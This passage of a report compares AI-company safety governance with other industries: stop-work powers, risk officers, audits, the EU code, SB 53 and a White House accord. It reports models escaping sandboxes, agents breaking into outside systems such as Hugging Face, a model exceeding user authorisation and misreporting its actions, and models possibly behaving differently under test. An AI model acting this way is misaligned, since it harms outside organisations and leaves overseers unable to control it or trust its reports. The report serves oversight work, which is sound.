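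Anthropic's reason for the change was that pausing on its own would do little good if less careful developers carried on. This is a serious argument, and it would apply to any company in a race. But the change also shows how much a safety officer's power depends on the policy the officer enforces, because an officer who could once have pointed to a rule now has to win an argument about strategy. Lehman's managers similarly raised the bank's risk limit when the bank exceeded it. Anthropic's procedure was better, because its board had to approve the change and the company published it.

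### Duties in the European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public or the economy as a whole. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

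The code's chapter on safety and security comes closer than any other rule to requiring a chief risk officer at an AI company. Signatories must:

- give a board committee or another suitable body the task of overseeing these risks
- make at least one senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring how the company manages them
- arrange for internal audit or a similar function to check that this works
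- give all of these people enough staff, money, information and computing power

Under the code, the executive who monitors the risks must not also be in charge of research or product development. Kaplan, as Anthropic's chief science officer, would not seem to qualify, so the company may need to give this duty to someone else. The code also forbids companies to retaliate against workers who raise concerns with the authorities.

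Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but may publish only a summary, so the office may know about safety roles that SaferAI could not see. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. A company must not go ahead if the risks are unacceptable, but the company itself is the first to judge whether they are.

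California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that covers both the internal use and the release of their models, and describe the governance practices that ensure they follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a company that says it "may consider" a pause does not break its framework by deciding against one.

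SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company, and can sue if their employer retaliates. Large developers must have an anonymous channel for such reports and regularly inform their directors about the reports. An offshore worker who loses their job for stopping work has no comparable remedy under the federal stop-work rules. But SB 53 does not let the employees it protects stop the work that creates the danger.

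### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. The accord calls for companies to prevent models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways.

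The accord set out four layers of controls and audits but gave no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December.

| Layer | What it should do | What the companies have promised, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
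| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

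The accord's structure is roughly the three lines model with an outside auditor and a board committee at the end. It could be a substantial improvement for companies that scored zero on internal audit. The second layer has the most promising wording. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as requiring companies to "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work and that any issues "are remediated". A determined team could use this wording to insist on repairs, but its members would still be employees, and the accord does not protect them if managers disagree.

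The deadlines are also weaker than they look, and a company could meet all of them without anyone having examined a model. The companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the committee meeting, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also due to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor who started immediately might have little to check the controls against.

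The accord also does not penalise a company that misses them. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Public promises have some force, because journalists and competitors will notice if a company has no auditor in January. They will find it much harder to notice if the company keeps important evidence from its auditor.

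Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from strict standards for them, but other industries have had similar problems. For example, HBOS's own auditor investigated Paul Moore's dismissal.

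The accord also lacks a clear test of independence for the board committee. An AI company could choose a recently retired executive, whom the Federal Reserve would not let chair a large bank's risk committee.

None of the four layers includes an express power to stop a release. The internal team checks, the auditor assesses, and the committee oversees and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. A committee could argue that delaying the model is the only way to fix a serious problem, and the chief executive could reply that a software patch after release would be enough. Desai assumes that the developer would decide whether an auditor's finding justified restricting a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the power to stop a release, which the accord leaves out, so a new committee there with only the accord's duties would be weaker.

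The accord may still lead to firmer rules, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. American nuclear operators also began to inspect one another voluntarily after Three Mile Island, but they already had a regulator that could shut them down.

### Who ordered the halts at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and lasted two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned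 reinforcement learning run on hold.

Another model escaped on 20 September. It was supposed to be offline, but it found a way to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

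So at least one person on duty could stop a run. In June, the on-call staff had also decided for themselves to let a suspicious test continue, which suggests that OpenAI had given them the authority to end it. It is less clear whether everyone who saw the September alert had that authority, or whether they assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. Even clear authority might not have been enough, as in the Richmond refinery fire.

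Better equipment solves only part of this problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene". In September, making that decision took far longer. The American offshore rules address the human part of the problem by specifying in advance who may stop work and who may restart it.

Later in September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. TechSpot reports that work would resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and finished additional adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the safeguards fail. The model that escaped would not resume training. These conditions are more specific than "may consider", and they must have been expensive to meet. But OpenAI set them itself and would decide when it had met them.

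OpenAI also halted the release of a new model that month because the model had fallen short in safety tests. The concerns included whether it stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also approved, but said outsiders needed a way to find out how the company had made the decision, and that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process".

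These halts are the best evidence so far that a leading AI company will accept a costly delay for safety reasons. But refusing to stop would also have hurt the company, since OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems and the Senate was investigating. The published accounts attribute the decisions to OpenAI as a whole, so it is unclear whether Kolter's committee ordered the release halt, approved it or only heard about it afterwards. If the company's leaders wanted to stop anyway, the committee's power to overrule them has yet to be tested.

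## Which features could carry over to AI developers

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, but a safety authority matters most when a company's leaders would rather continue. Older industries have useful ideas for that situation, although few of their safety roles could be transferred to AI developers unchanged. For example, a Qualified Person can refuse a batch of medicine partly because regulators have already approved the specification it must meet, and AI developers have no such specification. Individual features of these roles are easier to borrow, and some need much less support than others.

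Many people in the field favour roles of this kind. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, which 51 of the 92 specialists invited answered. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents gave an average of 1.4 to both appointing a chief risk officer and having a risk committee of the board, and 1.3 to having an internal audit team. Pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities averaged 1.6. But a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, and the paper suggests this may be partly because the survey described them in abstract terms, so a respondent could agree that a company needs a risk officer without deciding whether the officer should have the authority to stop a launch.

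### Stopping and restarting work

The offshore rule on stopping work would carry over best. Anyone monitoring a training run, a test or a group of AI agents could halt it without asking permission, and only one named person could restart it, after recording why it was safe. Engineers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a halt usually loses only hours of computing, which is far less disruptive than shutting down a refinery's crude unit.

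On a rig, the rule relies on workers who can recognise danger and on a regulator that can fine an operator for having no procedures. AI staff may find danger harder to recognise, because a model probing a network can look much like one doing its assigned task. A partial remedy, suggested by the Richmond fire, is to write the criteria for a halt in advance. For example, the person on duty could be required to stop any model that contacts an outside system during an offline test, even if the contact seems harmless.

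A developer should also improve on the American rule by giving the power to restart after a halt to someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule. The developer could keep other jobs ready to run on the idle chips, which would make a halt cheaper and so easier to call.

Halting a product after release is harder, since customers may depend on it. The company would need smaller steps, such as turning off one ability or moving users back to an earlier model.

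### The safety official's job and pay

The rules on chief risk officers at banks would also need little adapting. A committee of the board would approve the appointment, removal and pay of the head of safety, and the company would announce any departure and explain it to a regulator. These rules would not delay product launches, so a company could not cite competition as a reason to object to them.

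Pay is harder to separate from commercial success at an AI company than at a bank, because many AI company employees own shares, and a successful launch may be worth more to them than any bonus. The company could reduce this conflict by paying its head of safety mostly in cash.

At banks, this protection relies on supervisors who check that it exists, directors who know something about risk, and a board that can enforce its decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* recounts that board members reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them, and that some of them had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. A board in that position might also struggle to keep a head of safety whom the chief executive wanted to remove.

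### Information for the board

Directors need a way to tell whether the head of safety is right. Jonas Schuett points out in his paper on internal audit that non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from its executives. A head of audit tells them how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on how large the risks are.

Schuett suggests several things auditors could do at an AI developer. They could ask which dangerous capabilities the company does not test for, and whether test results predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. They could also sit in when researchers discuss the results, because the people who evaluate a model during training have often helped build it and may prefer the less worrying interpretation. Employees could take concerns to the auditors without sending secrets outside the company.

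He concedes that audits would cause friction and might delay a release by weeks or months. Few people know both auditing and AI, so he would train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. He also doubts that adoption should be voluntary, and expects that developers will eventually need regulation.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that such a team could audit the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions, including who can override a release check. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing decision-making is cheaper and the results last longer, but it can miss technical failures. For example, the credit agency Equifax had documented policies for handling security incidents in 2017, yet attackers got in through a known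 flaw that it had not fixed.

The paper favours an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. This arrangement seems sensible for a company with secrets to protect, since the head of audit can decide how much each specialist sees. However, it would not give anyone the power to stop a launch.

### Reporting rejected advice

A British nuclear operator must tell the regulator when it rejects its safety committee's advice. The same duty would be easy to apply to OpenAI, because its leaders can reject recommendations from the company's Safety Advisory Group. They would still make the final decision, but would have to send their reasons for rejecting the advice to a public body within a day or two, and before the launch if possible.

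In Britain, the duty works because the operator needs a site licence and the regulator employs inspectors who understand reactors. The EU's AI Office comes closest, as it already receives companies' safety frameworks and the European Commission can fine the companies. American developers need no licence to train or release a model. They could begin by notifying the outside auditor and the board committee called for in the White House accord, but neither can punish a company for a bad decision.

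Companies may resist. In the 2023 survey, telling a government before releasing a powerful model scored only 0.9, and respondents from AI companies gave it 0.5, though the difference between groups could be due to chance. Companies would reveal much less if they had to report only rejected advice.

It would also help officials decide what to check. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 lets government bodies verify companies' claims about risk. Officials cannot verify every claim, and a disagreement between a company's leaders and its own experts is a good place to start. As in Britain, though, advisers could avoid a confrontation by phrasing a serious worry as a comment.

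### An executive who answers for safety

Every AI company already has a chief executive, so naming that person as answerable for safety would change little by itself. The aviation rule has force because an airline needs the regulator's permission to fly, and Britain's bank rules have force because managers can be personally penalized. The chief executive of an AI company in the United States faces nothing similar.

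The part about the budget is more useful. The scarce resource at an AI developer is often computing power, and safety tests compete with training the next model for the same chips. The accountable executive could be required to publish how much computing power the safety teams requested and how much they received. Chevron's specialists had asked for better pipe for years, and the company might have bought it if its refusals had been public.

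AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) instead proposes that AI developers divide up their risks as financial firms do, with a different person following each type of danger, such as malware or threats to national security. These risk owners would meet regularly as a committee. They would probably spot new threats sooner than a chief executive who also has to run the company. But responsibility for the Nimrod's airworthiness had also been spread among many people, so someone would still have to be accountable for all the risks together.

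### Requirements and waivers

An AI developer could borrow the Columbia investigators' idea and set up a small team, separate from research and product development, to be responsible for the safety requirements for training, testing and release. Staff who wanted to skip a test or loosen a control would need a written waiver from the team. Each waiver should expire after a few months, so that old ones do not pile up unreviewed as NASA's did.

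An independent safety authority would work well for matters that engineers understand, such as which networks a model can reach during a test, how much of its activity the monitoring covers, and who may switch off an alarm. The US Navy's version relies on requirements that experienced engineers wrote and that a submarine can meet. AI developers have some requirements like that, mostly borrowed from computer security.

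Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are less settled. A team responsible for them would be defending its best guess, and researchers would often have good reasons to ask for a change. The framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, which SaferAI later used to score companies, offers some help. Under it, developers would define their thresholds clearly and do much of the risk management before the final training run, when nobody has yet promised customers a launch date.

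A company can also avoid asking for a waiver by rewriting the requirement. Anthropic did this openly when it dropped its promise to pause. Only a requirement set by someone outside the company would prevent this.

### A signature for each release

A named person could certify each AI release, as a Qualified Person certifies each batch of a medicine. However, each batch is a copy of a medicine that regulators have already approved, while a new AI model is more like a new medicine, which a company cannot approve for itself.

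The European arrangement also relies on a specification, a profession with required qualifications, and the threat of suspension. A certifier at an AI developer would have none of these at first. Asking that person to certify that a model is "safe" would mean holding them responsible for what is only an opinion.

A narrower certificate is possible now. The signatory could confirm that the company ran the required tests on the exact version it will release, that the promised safeguards are switched on, and that somebody has resolved every open safety question or obtained a waiver. This would catch mistakes such as testing one version and releasing another. It would suit updates to an existing model particularly well, since they come often and delaying one does little harm. But the certificate would not rule out a danger that the tests do not cover, like the nitrosamines in valsartan.

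### California's recommendations

Several of these features need a regulator or an outside standard, and California may supply both. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that state agencies prepared with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state, not the companies, would set minimum safety standards. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and verified procedures for shutting down their models.

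The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Another power would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Minimum standards would give the person who owns a company's requirements some rules that the chief executive could not rewrite. The power to order a shutdown would matter less often, because officials would have to learn about and understand an emergency before they could act. That power would still change discussions inside a company, although at Davis-Besse the regulator prepared a shutdown order and then accepted a delay.

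California is also starting to build something like a profession. One new law sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Another creates a system for certifying organisations that review models for safety risks. But the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes their role as recommending how to address those risks, so they would be advisers too.

Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reported in September that the proposals for the experts to consider included placing independent verifiers inside AI companies. These verifiers would learn far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but after a year of working alongside company staff, they might also start to share the company's views.

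None of the November recommendations is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### Objections

AI changes faster than the industries these features come from. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear power is therefore probably the wrong source of methods, and that finance is better because traders can lose millions in seconds. This is a fair point about methods of assessing risk, but it applies less to rules on who may halt a test or dismiss the head of safety, which do not depend on what the latest model can do. Finance is also an odd example, since Lehman's risk staff measured fast-moving risks every day and its managers exceeded the risk limits anyway.

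The speed of AI development is a problem for any safety process that takes time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. The paper recommends auditing different things at different intervals and keeping some staff free for urgent reviews. GovAI describes a similar problem for legislators, who can act too early and lock in bad rules or wait and leave people exposed to serious harm. Features that only change who makes a decision or create a record are less likely to become obsolete than a numerical limit.

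A more serious difficulty is that there is no accepted measure of whether a model is safe. Testers may not think of the right test, and Schuett worries that models could learn to behave differently when they are being tested. This weakens the case for certification, which needs a standard, much more than the case for letting someone halt a suspicious run, which needs only a reason for concern. Requiring the company to show that a model is safe, as the Qualified Person's rules do for a doubtful batch, would not fully solve the problem, because without an agreed test, approval could depend on how strict the reviewer is.

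Most of the people who understand these models work for the companies that build them. The FAA had the same problem with Boeing, and the results are not encouraging. A company can reduce the conflict of interest by barring reviewers from judging work they recently helped with, and by hiring outside specialists. The 2023 survey offers some evidence that insiders are not hostile to oversight, since respondents from AI companies agreed with the 50 practices more strongly on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). But the list included practices that some of these companies already followed or planned to adopt, so respondents who agreed were partly endorsing their own employers.

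Rivals may not wait while one company investigates. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for abandoning its promise to pause on its own. That is a good reason to avoid a long pause, but not to stop the board from setting the head of safety's pay, which wouldn't slow the company down. Where a feature does cause delays, competitors should adopt it together. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that similar groups of AI companies could use their members' expertise to reduce risks without burdening them excessively. It makes recommendations to both national regulators and the industry.

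The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO in 1979, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. The idea that they should scrutinise one another scored only 0.7 in the 2023 survey. A common legal requirement would be more dependable, although a Californian law would not bind a developer in China.

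Internal use creates another gap, because a company can use a model for months without releasing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before there was any release to sign off on. Gomez and colleagues note that outside assurance still mostly doesn't cover internal use. A developer could require a signature before a large training run, before staff first give the model access to tools, and before many more staff start using it. California's proposal for testing at every stage follows the same reasoning.

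A safety official with little power could make things worse by reassuring people, as chief risk officers may have done at some banks. A company can reduce this risk by publishing what the official may and may not do, how often the official has refused something, and how often others have overruled those refusals. If the official can only advise, the company should say so and not count the post among its safeguards.

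### Two days before a launch

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Thursday. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can "reliably" break into well-defended computer networks, and installing them would take three weeks. In earlier tests, the model failed all ten attempts on a practice network. On Tuesday, a tester tries a new way of prompting the model, and it succeeds in three of ten attempts.

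People who want to launch have a reasonable case. If the new prompts made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the second set of attempts about one time in ten, and somebody may have set up the practice network incorrectly. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance of getting in at least once.

In the first case, the chief executive decides and everyone else advises. The tester tells a manager, who spends the afternoon checking the result. On Wednesday, the safety advisers read a two-page summary and recommend a delay until someone has rebuilt the network and repeated the test. The chief executive knows that a rival will launch next week and that large customers have planned around Thursday. He thanks the advisers, orders closer monitoring and launches on time. He is entitled to do this, and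 he may be right.

The warning could also have been lost before it reached the chief executive. The manager might have blamed the network, or whoever wrote the summary might have called the results "mixed". A more cautious chief executive would have waited, but there is no reason to expect one under this arrangement. Nobody outside the company will hear about the disagreement unless an employee reports it.

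Now suppose the company has borrowed three features. First, any tester can put the launch on hold, and only the head of safety can lift it, which she must do in writing. Second, the board decides whether to remove her and what to pay her. Third, the board's safety committee can overrule her, but the company must then report the decision and its reasons to a regulator before the launch.

The tester places the hold on Tuesday morning. The head of safety has engineers rebuild the network overnight, and the model succeeds in five of 20 new attempts. She refuses to lift the hold. The chief executive appeals to the committee, which meets by video on Wednesday evening. It has to choose between a three-week delay and a letter explaining why it ignored its own expert, and many directors would choose the delay.

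When a result is ambiguous and colleagues have worked on the model for a year, the tester may prefer to mention it to a manager and let the manager decide, as people did at Richmond, instead of calling a hold. A rule could remove that choice by requiring a hold whenever the model succeeds on a test it used to fail.

The head of safety could make the wrong decision without anyone pressing her. Nobody has defined "reliably", and she may honestly conclude that a quarter of attempts does not count as reliably. The board's control over her job would not prevent this mistake, because it only protects her from punishment. Even if she sees the danger, she may own shares that would lose value after a delay, or worry that the chief executive will leave her out of future meetings.

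The committee hears two confident people disagree and has no technical staff of its own to judge between them. Auditors could not help in time, since even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. They could have helped months earlier by asking what "reliably" meant and why the testers had tried only one way of prompting the model.

If the committee overrules the head of safety, the regulator may receive the company's letter at midnight. It would need someone on staff who can understand the letter and has the power to act before morning. California's proposed shutdown power might not apply, because five break-ins on a practice network are probably not an emergency yet. The letter would still have some value afterwards, because the company could not claim that nobody had warned it.

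These features could also delay a harmless launch. The repeated test might be misleading too, in which case the company would have lost three weeks of sales for no benefit. A company that wants the protection has to accept some false alarms, and should judge the head of safety by what she knew on Wednesday.

The arrangement has another gap, because a hold on Thursday's launch does not stop the company from using the model internally. Its engineers may have been using the model to write software for a month, and the new prompts work just as well on the company's own network.
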